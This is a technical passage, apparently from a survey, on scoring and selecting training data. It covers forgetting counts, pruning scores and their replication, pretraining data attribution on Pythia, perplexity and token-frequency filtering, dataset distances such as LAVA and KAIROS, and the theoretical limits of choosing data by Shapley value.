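The method works well until most labels are wrong. On CIFAR-100 with 20% or 40% wrong labels, it did slightly better than training on just the uncorrupted examples, perhaps because it also removed errors in the original dataset. On CIFAR-10, its lead over the best competing method was about one point or less.

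When Pleiss and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-100 without adding any errors, it removed 13% of the images and lowered the test error by 1.2 points. Removing those images helped on balance, but they were not necessarily all mislabelled. Feldman argues that a network learns a lone example of a rare subpopulation by memorising it. The network also learns the made-up class by memorising, so some rare examples could fall below the cut-off.

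Random errors are also the easiest kind to find. Systematic errors, such as one clinic's miscoding, are harder because they raise one another's margins, just as they raise one another's nearest-neighbour values.

*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) proposes a different test, which splits the data in half and trains a model on one half until it gets every example right. Training then continues on the other half only, and the test records when the model forgets each example from the first half.

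The paper analyses this procedure for a linear model with more parameters than it needs. The first half of the data contains one mislabelled example, one rare example and one complex example, meaning one from a distribution that is harder to learn. The second half contains no mislabelled or rare examples. If the second stage of training continues indefinitely, the model keeps the complex example but forgets the other two, the mislabelled one much faster than the rare one. The difference in speed makes sense, because the second half contains correct examples that contradict the wrong label but nothing that directly contradicts the rare example.

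Second-split forgetting therefore separates all three kinds of difficulty in theory, whereas a forgetting count from ordinary training mixes them. The second half of a real dataset would contain its own errors and rare cases, so the separation is likely to be less clean than in the proof.

A damaged input can also look like a wrong label. Toneva and colleagues added heavy noise to the pixels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 images and left the labels alone. The network forgot these images about as often as it forgot images with random labels. A doctor could not tell from a high forgetting count whether the diagnosis was wrong or the scan was damaged.

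### Do the scores repeat?

The best-known failure to replicate concerns the GraNd scores that Paul and colleagues computed before training. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with the original code and with a new, much faster implementation. In both, removing examples by these scores did no better than removing them at random. The scores mostly tracked the norm of the input vector, as they do in a single-layer network.

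The original result came from a bug. When the code asked for checkpoint 0, the untrained network, the library treated the zero as if no number had been given and loaded the latest checkpoint, so the scores attributed to untrained networks came from trained ones. The library's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues did not know about it and did not rerun their experiments. The results for EL2N, and for GraNd after a few epochs of training, did replicate.

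In their corrected paper, Paul and colleagues also tested three scores that ignore the label, computing them before training and at epoch 20. None did significantly better than random removal, so the useful information came from how the model's prediction compared with the label.

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, asked whether forgetting repeats in fine-tuning, where a network starts from parameters learned on other data. They fine-tuned two networks pretrained on ImageNet, the convolutional ResNet-18 and the transformer DeiT-Small. The datasets were 2,064 retinal scans in seven classes and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. After every epoch, they checked which training images the network classified correctly.

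The first version of the study, from April 2026, reported that forgetting was almost random, with a rank correlation of about 0.01 between two runs with different seeds. Daga and Ramu later found a mistake in this comparison. The seed also changed which images were in the training set, and they had matched images by their position in the list, so they were mostly comparing different images. When they matched the images from the same runs by file name, the correlation rose to between 0.35 and 0.53.

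They then fixed the training set and repeated each configuration with ten seeds. These are the average rank correlations between two runs:

| Images | Network | Forgetting count | Epoch at which the network first got the image right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | ResNet-18 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Retinal scans | DeiT-Small | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Birds | ResNet-18 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Birds | DeiT-Small | 0.37 | 0.56 |

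Toneva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 when training from scratch on CIFAR-10. Theirs is a Pearson correlation, so it isn't directly comparable with the fine-tuning figure, but fine-tuning also makes forgetting counts less informative. The fine-tuning runs lasted roughly 20 to 50 epochs instead of 200, and the networks never forgot between 55% and 77% of the images after first classifying them correctly, so most images are tied at zero.

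Averaging over several runs helps. If two runs correlate at $r$ and differ only by independent noise, two separate averages of $k$ runs each correlate at

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.892$ and $k = 5$, the formula gives 0.976, the value Toneva and colleagues measured. With $r = 0.37$, averages of ten runs would correlate at about 0.85, although the formula is only approximate for rank correlations. Averaging can therefore make fine-tuning scores reliable, but it takes about ten times the compute of a single run.

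The scores also depend on the network. Daga and Ramu compared the 10% of images that each of two networks forgot most readily. The networks shared about 45% of these on the retinal scans and 25% on the birds, where chance would give 10%. But Paul and colleagues found that EL2N scores from one network worked as well for pruning another network's data as that network's own scores. Pruning needs a much less precise ordering than identifying the hardest individual examples does, because most pruning mistakes swap examples of similar difficulty near the cut-off.

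### Removing many examples together

A learning-history score describes how a model learned one example while training on all the others. Freese and Theunissen tested what happens to this information as the other examples are removed. They computed forgetting counts and EL2N scores for synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaged them over ten networks, and removed examples until almost none were left.

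Without label noise, using the scores to remove about 40% of the synthetic data, 90% of MNIST or 40% of CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy only slightly. Random removal did nearly as well, trailing the scores by about two points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and by less on the other two datasets. At this moderate level of removal, it made little difference whether the easiest or the hardest examples were removed first. Much of the saving therefore came from redundancy in the data rather than from the scores.

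When only a very small part of the data was left, removing examples at random worked better than using either score, and keeping the examples rated least important worked better than keeping those rated most important.

Suppose 50 of the hospital's records describe its most common kind of patient. The model learns each one early because the other 49 are similar, so all 50 get low scores. Deleting any one of them would not hurt the model, but a procedure that deletes the lowest-scoring records first would remove all 50, and the model would never learn about that kind of patient. Keeping a random 5% of the records would leave two or three of them. Leave-one-out has the same weakness with duplicates.

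When Freese and Theunissen gave 30% of the examples wrong labels, keeping the high scorers ruined accuracy because they included the mislabelled examples, which made up a growing share of the data as more was pruned. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reversing the EL2N ranking to keep the low scorers worked almost as well as using a ranking based on which labels were actually wrong. Whether to keep high or low scorers thus depends on how many labels are wrong, which the user has to find out some other way.

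Which examples to keep also depends on how much data there is. Sorscher and colleagues showed theoretically that, for a simple linear classifier, it is best to keep the hardest examples when data are plentiful and the easiest when data are scarce. Experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed the same switch.

Sorscher and colleagues argue that pruning with a good enough score could make test error fall much faster than usual with dataset size, provided that the share removed grows with the dataset. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score cannot deliver this improvement and is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less.

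Fine-tuning may be an exception. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a network that had already trained on a large set of photographs, and found that using 10% of CIFAR-10 could match the accuracy of using all of it. The earlier training had probably taught the network what it would have learned from the easy images that were removed.

### Which uses the evidence supports

The best-supported use of these scores is finding wrong labels for a person to check. With 20% random labels in CIFAR-10, the network forgot every mislabelled image at least once, and the images it forgot most often were mislabelled. The area under the margin had precision and recall of at least 90% when many labels were wrong, but did less well when few were, so in a fairly clean dataset more of the flagged records will be correctly labelled. Deleting flagged records automatically is riskier, because nobody checks whether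 a strange record is a mistake or the only example of a rare disease.

Moderate pruning of clean, redundant data is also well supported on small image datasets, especially if several later models will use the smaller dataset. Pruning to a small fraction of the data is well supported only if the network has already trained on similar data.

Training more often on hard examples has little support. Daga and Ramu sampled the images that a network forgot most readily up to 28 times as often as the others, but none of their 48 comparisons with uniform sampling was significant after correction for multiple tests. With three seeds per comparison, they could have detected only gains of about four points or more, so a small benefit remains possible. They suggest that extra practice is unnecessary, because the networks had a 47% to 70% chance of getting a forgotten image right again at the next epoch.

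## Scores computed from pretraining without a target task

A hospital can use patients with known diagnoses as its target set, but a company pretraining a language model has no equivalent, because people will use the model to summarise letters, write code and do things nobody has thought of yet. Nishida and colleagues argue that it is hard to find a benchmark or validation set that represents such general ability. They add that task-based scores are difficult to compare across a long run, since an early checkpoint may have learned part of what a task needs and still fail at it. They therefore measure each example against the run's final parameters.

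### Distance to the final parameters

Let $\theta^*$ be the final parameters and $\Delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$ the change that update $t$ makes. The contribution of the update's batch is the fall in the squared distance to $\theta^*$:

$$\lVert\theta^*-\theta_t\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2 = 2\,\Delta_t\cdot(\theta^*-\theta_t) - \lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2$$

The first term is positive when the update points toward the final parameters. The second term subtracts the squared length of the step, because a long step can overshoot or drift sideways.

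To divide this among the examples, Nishida and colleagues assume plain gradient descent, where the update is a sum of one piece per example, $\Delta_{t,i} = -\eta\, g_i$. The score of example $i$ is then

$$s_i = 2\,\Delta_{t,i}\cdot(\theta^*-\theta_t) - \Delta_{t,i}\cdot\Delta_t$$

This is the second-order in-run Shapley value, with utility measured as the fall in squared distance to the final parameters instead of the fall in target loss. The scores in a batch sum to the batch's contribution, and the scores over a run sum to the squared distance between the starting and final parameters.

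Take the earlier batch of two examples, with a learning rate of 0.1, and suppose that the final parameters lie one unit away in the direction $(0, 1)$:

| Example | Gradient | Its part of the update | Score | First-order value against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 0) | (−0.2, 0) | −0.06 | +0.2 |
| $b$ | (1, −4) | (−0.1, 0.4) | +0.61 | −0.1 |

The squared distance falls from 1 to 0.45, and the two scores sum to the difference of 0.55. Example $a$ changes only the first parameter, which already has its final value, while $b$ mostly raises the second parameter, as the full run does. Both scores have the opposite sign from those computed against the target, because the loss on that target falls when the second parameter goes down. The rest of the training data evidently pushed that parameter up.

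The exact formula needs the parameters at every update, but public releases contain only some checkpoints. Nishida and colleagues therefore treat all the examples between two neighbouring checkpoints $c$ and $c'$ as one large batch that the model processed at $c$:

$$s_i \approx \Delta_{c,i}\cdot\left[2(\theta^*-\theta_c) - (\theta_{c'}-\theta_c)\right]$$

The bracket is the same for every example in the interval, so scoring an example takes one gradient and one dot product, as in TracInCP, with the bracket in place of the target's gradient.

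### Eighteen training runs

Nishida and colleagues applied the score to Pythia, a family of open language models released with their training data and 154 checkpoints per model. They used six sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the PolyPythias, 12 repeat runs of two smaller sizes with different random seeds. Each run had 143,000 updates. For each interval between checkpoints, they sampled 1,000 passages that the model had trained on at that point.

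In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average score peaked around update 40,000 and then declined. Until about update 70,000, at most around 1% of the passages had negative scores, meaning they moved the model away from its final parameters. Near the end of training, 8% to 10% had negative scores.

The comparison of subjects used 100 passages from each of 26 domains in every interval. In the first half of training, scientific and computing texts were common among the lowest-scoring 5%, and literary texts were relatively prominent among the high scorers. Later, technical texts became more common at the top and literary texts at the bottom. For instance, an interview transcript scored near the top early in training and a web page's menu code near the bottom, and a passage of dialogue from a novel was among the lowest scorers late in training.

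Nishida and colleagues' detailed results are more mixed than their description of this crossover as broadly consistent across models. Among the lowest-scoring passages, the four models with at least 410 million parameters showed similar shifts, while in the two smallest models technical texts became more common towards the end. They suggest that small models go through the same phases more slowly. Among the highest-scoring passages, no single shift appeared in all six sizes. The order of the data mattered slightly more than the starting parameters, but changing the random seed made little difference except in one repeat run whose training had failed, with sudden jumps in the loss. In such a run, a high score means only that a passage helped to move the model towards a bad endpoint.

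Each difficulty level's share of the total score also changed during training. In the middle of training, the fifth of passages hardest for a larger model to predict rose from 20% to 25% of the total (after rescaling scores to positive numbers), and the easiest fifth fell to 15%. The shares were more even early and late. This conflicts with the common idea that a model should progress from easy texts to hard ones. It fits better with the practice of adding more mathematics and code late in pretraining, although the study did not change the data mixture to see whether the final model improved.

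### How far the scores can be trusted

Nishida and colleagues checked the checkpoint approximation by repeating three stretches of training for the smallest model and saving the parameters at every update. The Pearson correlation between the approximate and exact scores was 0.62 for updates 1,000 to 2,000, 0.81 for updates 10,000 to 11,000 and 0.95 for updates 100,000 to 101,000. The approximation is weakest early on, when the parameters change most between checkpoints. The check doesn't measure error from ignoring the optimiser, because even the exact score assumes plain gradient descent, while the Pythia models were trained with an adaptive optimiser. This mismatch can cause large errors, as it does for in-run values.

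The scores depend on the endpoint as well. Nishida and colleagues recomputed them for the 1.4-billion model with earlier checkpoints in place of the final one, and averaged the agreement over five intervals:

| Checkpoint used as endpoint | Rank correlation with the original scores | Shared top 5% | Intervals that start after this checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | −0.554 | 6% | 4 of 5 |
| 70,000 | −0.174 | 32% | 3 of 5 |
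| 120,000 | 0.566 | 68% | 1 of 5 |
| 140,000 | 0.997 | 97% | 0 of 5 |

The last column explains part of the disagreement. Most of the intervals begin after checkpoint 30,000, so an update that carries the run forward moves the model away from that endpoint. Even at 120,000, if the one later interval were completely reversed, the average correlation in the other four could still be 0.96. The table therefore shows that the exact stopping point hardly matters, but it doesn't show how much the scores for early passages would have changed if the company had stopped training halfway.

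In the batch of two, $a$ would score 0.34 and $b$ would score 0.01 if the final parameters lay in the direction $(-1, 0)$ instead.

Distance between parameters is also an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next moves the parameters a long way but leaves every prediction unchanged. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge this and note that measuring the change in predictions would take far more compute.

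### Comparison with target-based scores

Nishida and colleagues then gave the same passages TracIn-style scores against four targets, each with 1,000 held-out passages, from literature, science, computing and hobbies.

The results depended heavily on the target. Early in training, the highest-scoring texts came disproportionately from the target's own domain, most strongly for science. Technical texts were common among the lowest-scoring texts early on when the target was literature or hobbies. The shift from literature to technical text did not appear consistently.

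Both scores can be right, because they measure different things. A high distance score means that a passage pushed the model in the direction the whole run was taking, which isn't evidence that it helped with literature, science or any other task. A high score against a science target means that the passage lowered the loss on science at that moment. Its effect on the loss on novels has to be measured separately.

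Scores also depend on the target within the narrower field of code. In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code, then scored samples by how much one training step on each lowered the loss on held-out programming problems. The most useful samples differed considerably between tasks, such as Python and the database language SQL. They also changed during training and settled only in the later stages.

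### Perplexity filtering

The distance score requires a finished run with saved checkpoints and a gradient for every example. Engineers who have to choose among billions of web pages before training use cheaper signals, and perplexity is one of the most common. It measures how badly a reference model predicts a text. If the model gives the $N$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

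$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ln p_j\right)$$

A text of three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Perplexity requires no target set or labels, but it depends on the reference model. A model trained mostly on encyclopedia articles will give chat messages a high perplexity.

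Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, took 7.6 billion tokens of web text that had already passed simple filters and ranked it by perplexity, using reference models of up to 52 billion parameters. They kept the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking and trained new models with 124 million parameters on it. Keeping the middle half lowered perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Keeping the middle beat random removal at every dataset size, and keeping the lowest-perplexity text was never the best choice.

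Two scores that take more compute did worse, and selecting data with either one did not beat training on all of it. One was a version of EL2N for text, which averages the error norm over the tokens and over ten models. The other was the share of a passage's second 32 tokens that a model reproduces exactly after reading the first 32.

Researchers disagree on which part of the ranking to keep. *ICLHerd* (2026) lists methods that keep the hardest texts, the easiest or those in the middle. Choosing among these for a given dataset requires training several models and comparing them on held-out text, so the choice usually depends on a target set even though the score doesn't.

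Perplexity filtering can also make a good dataset worse. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth et al., 2026) used it to pick 14.4 million documents from ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents already curated partly using reference-model scores. The filter kept documents from the middle of the perplexity range, which is the usual advice for filtered data. At all five model sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the filtered data gave a higher loss on held-out ClimbMix text than a random selection did (0.727 against 0.706 bits per byte for the largest model). This test somewhat favours random selection, since a random sample has the same mixture as the held-out text, but the filter also did worse on an average of 22 other tasks at four of the five sizes.

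Selecting for low perplexity can also favour repetitive boilerplate, which is easy to predict. One selection rule from Meng and colleagues' automated search favours low-perplexity documents mainly when their word sequences are also varied.

Perplexity is not a substitute for a target-based score either. Xing and colleagues found that the code samples with the best perplexity scores differed substantially from those that lowered the loss on their programming problems.

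### Statistics of the data alone

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, use no reference model. They count how often each token occurs in the corpus, then compute the average log frequency of each document's tokens and the spread of the token frequencies. Ordinary prose mixes common function words with rarer content words in fairly stable proportions, so both numbers cluster around a typical value. The filter discards the documents farthest from the median. A page of blank lines has an unusually high average, a page in a foreign script has an unusually low one, and an unstructured list of nouns often has an unusual spread.

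They filtered 6.3 billion tokens of mixed text down to half and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters. The scores below run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect answers:

| Filter | Time to filter | Average over 20 benchmarks | Mathematics and other symbolic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.8 | 13.2 |
| Perplexity | 216 GPU hours | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Token frequencies | 0.25 hours | 9.2 | 11.1 |

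Most of the 216 hours went into training the reference model, so the time saved would be smaller for anyone who already had one. All the models are weak, and a one-point gap between the two filters is little evidence that either is better. The last column is more informative. It shows that filtering lowered scores on symbolic problems, probably because code and mathematics look like outliers in a corpus of web pages.

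The same thing happens to minority languages. When Seo and colleagues mixed Chinese text into an English corpus at 1% of its size, the filter marked nearly all of it as noise. Above 20%, it marked Chinese no more often than chance. They present this as an advantage, since a model can't learn a language from a few pages. But a statistic computed without a target measures how typical a text is, so filtering by it can remove rare material that someone needs.

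### A target distribution instead of a training run

Several methods lie between the two kinds because they use a target set but do not train the model whose data they score. DSIR, a method for web text, counts word sequences in a hand-picked reference collection, such as books and Wikipedia, and favours documents with similar counts. It averaged 7.6 in Seo and colleagues' comparison, but they left it out of a second test on code because they had no obvious reference collection for it.

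*LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compares whole labelled datasets using the Wasserstein distance, the least total effort needed to move the training examples until they match the target set. The effort for one pair of examples is the distance between their inputs plus a weighted distance between their labels. Labels have no natural distance, so the method uses the Wasserstein distance between the groups of inputs with those labels. An example's value depends on how the total would change if that example counted for slightly more. The solver that finds the least-effort way of moving the data already produces these rates of change, so the values take almost no extra computation.

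Just and colleagues justify the distance with a bound that holds for any sufficiently smooth model:

$$L_{\text{target}} \le L_{\text{train}} + k\,\varepsilon\, W + O(kM)$$

Here $W$ is the distance between the datasets, $k$ and $\varepsilon$ limit how fast the loss and the model's predictions can change, and $M$ is the largest size of a prediction. The last term is small only if the training and target sets give similar inputs the same label. Wrong labels violate this condition, so the guarantee is weakest for finding them, which is one of the method's main uses.

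Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025), in *KAIROS*, criticise how LAVA turns the distance into individual values. The solver's rates of change are not unique, and LAVA uses a smoothed version of the distance to save time. Only 60% of LAVA's 100 highest-ranked points were also in the top 100 under an exact calculation, which removes each point and measures the distance again.

Their own method uses a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, for which the change has a simple formula. Let $k(x, x')$ be a similarity that equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With $m$ target examples and $n$ training examples, the score for the input is

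$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x^{\text{target}}_j, x_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} k(x_j, x_i)$$

A patient whose average similarity is 0.6 to the target patients and 0.4 to the other training patients scores +0.2. If the hospital had many more records like this one, and the second average rose to 0.7, the score would fall to −0.1 because the training data would have too many such patients. The top 100 under this formula overlapped 99% with the top 100 under the exact calculation. This overlap concerns the distance between datasets and does not test whether removing a point changes a model's accuracy.

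To account for labels, KAIROS trains a small classifier on the target set and subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the classifier's prediction and the recorded label. The penalty is EL2N's error norm, computed with a model trained only on clean data. Zhu and colleagues corrupted 20% of the examples in four image and text datasets and used 300 clean examples as the target. KAIROS ranked first at finding the corrupted examples in six of eight tests and second in the other two. In a separate test on film reviews, it needed 30 clean examples to reach the accuracy LAVA reached with 9,000.

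Because these distances don't depend on a model, a buyer can use them to price data before choosing one, but they can't describe how the data affect a particular model. The mistyped label in the textbook example ruined the line fitted with squared error and did not change the line fitted with absolute error, but a distance between datasets gives that point the same value in both cases.

*InfCLIP* computes scores from an existing teacher model, which others have already trained to match images with captions, instead of from a new training run. An image-caption pair scores highly if its caption fits the image, both resemble one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the caption differs from what the teacher would predict for that image. Scoring about three million pairs took under a minute. Removing the top-scoring 10% and retraining lowered ImageNet accuracy from 16.4% to 9.2%, compared with 15.0%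 after removing a random 10%.

Models trained on the best-scoring 30% to 40% of the pairs beat a model trained on all of them, both on ImageNet and on an average that included other image tasks. So a target-based score can also help with other tasks, at least when they are as closely related to the target as these. Adding examples from two other image collections to the target improved results on those collections and largely preserved accuracy on ImageNet.

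A variant of the same formula uses the training set as the target and adds up each image-caption pair's scores with its ten most related neighbours. When a tenth of the captions were shuffled, the mismatched pairs tended to score low, and the variant found them faster than a direct check of how well each caption fitted its image. The variant measures how well the rest of the data supports a pair, so errors that support one another could distort its scores, as they could Cleanlab's nearest-neighbour values.

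### Scoring with a pretrained model before fine-tuning

Researchers can also use a pretrained model to score fine-tuning data before fine-tuning it. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, using GPT-2 and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They used TRAK, which compresses the gradients of training and target examples into short lists of numbers and compares them, correcting for similarity among the training examples. They computed one set of scores with GPT-2 as downloaded and another after fine-tuning it on WikiText-2.

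To check the scores, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 50 random subsets of the data. For each target passage, they summed the scores of the examples in each subset and compared the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the models' actual outputs. The average rank correlation was 0.182 for the downloaded model's scores and 0.161 for the fine-tuned model's. The downloaded model's scores did at least as well, although both correlations are low.

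They obtained some signal even from networks with random parameters. On handwritten digits and on photographs of cats and dogs, TRAK scores from untrained networks predicted the effects of training subsets better than chance and helped find flipped labels. The formula behind the ghost dot product makes this plausible, since examples with similar inputs tend to have similar gradients even before training.

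Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the 60% of WikiText-2 training passages with the highest scores. Scores from the downloaded model and from the fine-tuned model led to similar losses, both lower than with random selection. However, they measured the loss on the same passages they had used as the target for the scores, so the gain over random selection would probably be smaller on new text.

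## Why the highest-valued examples may not make the best training set

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the 60% of passages with the highest scores. They followed the usual method, which is to rank the examples by value and train on the top $k$. Of all sets of $k$ examples, the top $k$ have the largest total value, so this method assumes that a set's total value is a good guide to the performance of a model trained on it.

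Shapley values don't guarantee that the highest-valued examples make the best training set. The efficiency axiom fixes the sum of the values over the whole dataset, but it doesn't require the values in a smaller set to add up to that set's utility. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) classes Data Shapley as an additive measure for this reason, even though the utility it starts from need not be additive.

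Some researchers found that selecting training data by Shapley value did much better than selecting at random, while others found almost no difference. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why the results differ in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*.

### Three games with the same values

They compare the earlier duplicate-data game with one in which each of three sources adds 1/3 to the value of any group it joins. The table adds another game, in which sources 1 and 2 are worth nothing separately and 2/3 together, for example because one has the scans and the other has the diagnoses.

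| Sources used for training | Separate data | Duplicate data | Complementary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2 only | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every source has a Shapley value of 1/3 in every column. But if a buyer can afford only two sources, sources 1 and 3 are as good as sources 1 and 2 when the data are separate, better when 1 and 2 are duplicates, and worse when 1 and 2 are complementary. The buyer can't tell from the Shapley values which case applies.

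The columns have different group scores, but the differences cancel out in the Shapley value. Adding an amount $c$ to the separate-data score of every group that contains exactly one of sources 1 and 2 gives the duplicate game when $c = 1/3$ and the complementary game when $c = -1/3$. This raises source 1's contribution by $c$ when it arrives before source 2 and lowers it by $c$ when it arrives after. Each happens in half of all orders, so source 1's value does not change. The same holds for source 2, and source 3 is unaffected.

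Larger datasets have far more of these patterns. A utility function for 1,000 patients assigns $2^{1000}-1$ scores, one to each non-empty subset, and the Shapley formula compresses them into 1,000 values.

### The impossibility theorem

Suppose an analyst knows the values and nothing else, and has to decide whether set $S_2$ would train a better model than set $S_1$. She can use any rule she likes, including one that involves chance. Wang and colleagues judge the rule by its worst case. Its true-positive rate is the lowest probability that she picks $S_2$, over all utility functions for which $S_2$ is better. Its true-negative rate is the lowest probability that she does not pick $S_2$, over all the other utility functions. They prove that

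$$\text{true-positive rate} + \text{true-negative rate} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the values already achieves a sum of 1.

In the three-source example, let $S_1$ be sources 1 and 2, and $S_2$ sources 1 and 3. If all the values are 1/3, the analyst sees the same numbers in every game with these values, so she picks $S_2$ with the same probability $p$. With duplicate data, $S_2$ is better, so her true-positive rate is at most $p$. With separate data the two sets tie, so her true-negative rate is at most $1-p$.

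The general proof shows that this can happen with any list of values. For three or more examples and any two different subsets, neither empty nor complete, one can construct two utility functions that have the given values but rank the subsets in opposite orders. The construction adds enough of a pattern that cancels out when the values are computed. Wang and colleagues prove the same for leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value. Leave-one-out does distinguish the duplicate game from the separate one, but other pairs of games share the same leave-one-out values.

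The general proof lets the added pattern be as large as necessary, but real accuracies are bounded. If scores must lie between 0 and 1 and the values are 1, 0 and 0, then source 1 must raise the score of every group it joins by 1, so the values determine every score. The claim that every list of values is uninformative is therefore false for bounded scores. The limit on the two rates still holds, because it needs only one pair of games that the analyst cannot tell apart, such as the separate and duplicate games.

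The theorem limits what anyone can conclude from the values without assuming something about the utility, but it does not show that selecting by value usually fails. The worst case is taken over every possible utility function, including ones that no learning algorithm would produce. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* and argue that the structure of real utilities can make the values informative. An analyst also usually knows more than the values. If she can see from the records that two of them are nearly identical, she can easily tell the games in the table apart.

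### When the top values are the right choice

Wang and colleagues identify two situations in which the top $k$ examples by Shapley value are the best $k$.

Choosing the highest-valued examples can give the best training set when the data is a mixture of clean and bad records. Suppose 900 of the hospital's 1,000 records are correct and 100 have the wrong diagnosis, and that replacing a wrong record with a correct one never makes a model worse, whatever the other records are. Every correct record then has at least as high a Shapley value as every wrong one, because the difference between their values is a weighted sum of the effects of replacing the wrong record with the correct one. No other set of 900 has higher utility than the 900 correct records, since replacing its wrong records with the missing correct ones never lowers the utility.

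This guarantee covers only the choice of exactly 900 records. If the hospital wants 300, the top 300 will all be correct (apart from ties), but they might be near copies of one another. The condition can also fail when bad data still contain useful information. A record of a rare disease with one wrong blood test may help a model more than the fiftieth clean record of a common disease.

The other situation is a utility that is a rising function of a sum of weights:

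$$U(S) = f\left(w_0 + \sum_{i\in S} w_i\right)$$

Here $f$ never decreases and $w_i$ is a fixed weight for example $i$. Wang and colleagues call these monotonically transformed modular functions. The best set of any size consists of the examples with the largest weights, and the Shapley values rank the examples in the same order as their weights. The function $f$ can flatten out, so returns can diminish, but they must diminish in the same way for every example.

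One utility of this form is the correctness of a kernel classifier on a single target patient. Each training record votes for its own label with a strength that depends on its similarity to the patient. A record's weight is the strength of its vote, positive if its label matches the patient's true diagnosis and negative otherwise. The prediction is correct when the weights sum to at least zero.

The duplicate game does not have this form. Source 2 would need a larger weight than source 3 because it scores higher alone, but a smaller weight because it adds less to source 1. The same problem arises when accuracy is measured on many target patients, since a record that strongly affects the prediction for one patient may hardly matter for another. Even if each patient's prediction depends on a sum of weights, the average accuracy over patients may not.

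### Clean and noisy data

Wang and colleagues tested these ideas on small datasets of 200 training and 2,000 target examples, mostly with logistic regression. They estimated the Shapley values from 40,000 utility measurements, enough for about 200 random orders. For comparison, they drew 50,000 random subsets of each size and recorded the average and highest accuracy. They then repeated the experiment after flipping different shares of the training labels.

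On the original data, the top-valued examples sometimes did slightly better than the average random subset and sometimes did worse. They did much worse than the best random subset. When many labels were flipped, they matched or beat the best random subset. Small neural networks gave similar results. All accuracies were measured on the target set used to compute the values. This favours Data Shapley over the average random subset, yet it still gained little on the original data.

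The results explain much of the earlier disagreement. A method can beat random selection just by avoiding wrong labels when the data contains them. If all the examples are sound, it has to choose a combination that works well together, and a single number per example contains little information about which combinations do.

The same paper proposes a check that predicts when selection by value will work. It fits a function of the form $f(w_0 + \sum w_i)$ to the measured utilities of some subsets and tests how well the function predicts the utilities of others. The score is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the utilities, so 0 is a perfect fit and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. Wang and colleagues fitted a small network of this form to 32,000 of the 40,000 utilities and tested it on the other 8,000, so the check required no further training of the original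 model.

Wang and colleagues made 200 versions of each dataset, with 0–50% of the labels flipped, and selected 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the examples by value. The better the fit, the closer the selected set came to the best random subset. When the fit was poor, the results varied widely, as expected, because a good fit is sufficient but not necessary for success. They warn that the score is less reliable for comparing datasets from different fields. The versions of each dataset differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, and label noise improves both the fit and the selection. The check may therefore mostly detect noise, which would still be useful to someone who does not know how clean the data are.

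They also relate the fit to how similarly a model performs on overlapping subsets. Draw a random subset, then change the membership of each example with probability $(1-\rho)/2$ to get a second one. If the two utilities have correlation $r$, the error score of the best fit is at most

$$\frac{1-r}{1-\rho^2}$$

The bound is too loose to show that a fit is good. The correlation $r$ can't exceed $\rho$, even for a utility that is exactly a sum of weights, so the bound never falls below $1/(1+\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.3$, the largest setting in the experiments, the bound is at least 0.77. The evidence for a link between $r$ and the fit is their strong correlation in the experiments.

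### A separate value for each target example

Tian and colleagues use the Shapley value without averaging it over the target set before selecting. To show what averaging hides, they compare two training examples from the Pol dataset that have the same average value, 0.0036. The two examples' values across individual target examples had a correlation of only 0.176, so they helped with largely different cases.

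Their method, NASH, computes the value $\phi_i(v)$ of each training example $i$ for each target example $v$. It then looks for the set $M$ that maximises

$$\sum_{v} -\exp\left(-\lambda \sum_{i\in M}\phi_i(v)\right)$$

The inner sum estimates how well $M$ covers target $v$. The exponential curve rises steeply and then flattens, so improving a poorly covered target counts for more than improving a well-covered one. The setting $\lambda$ controls how quickly the curve flattens.

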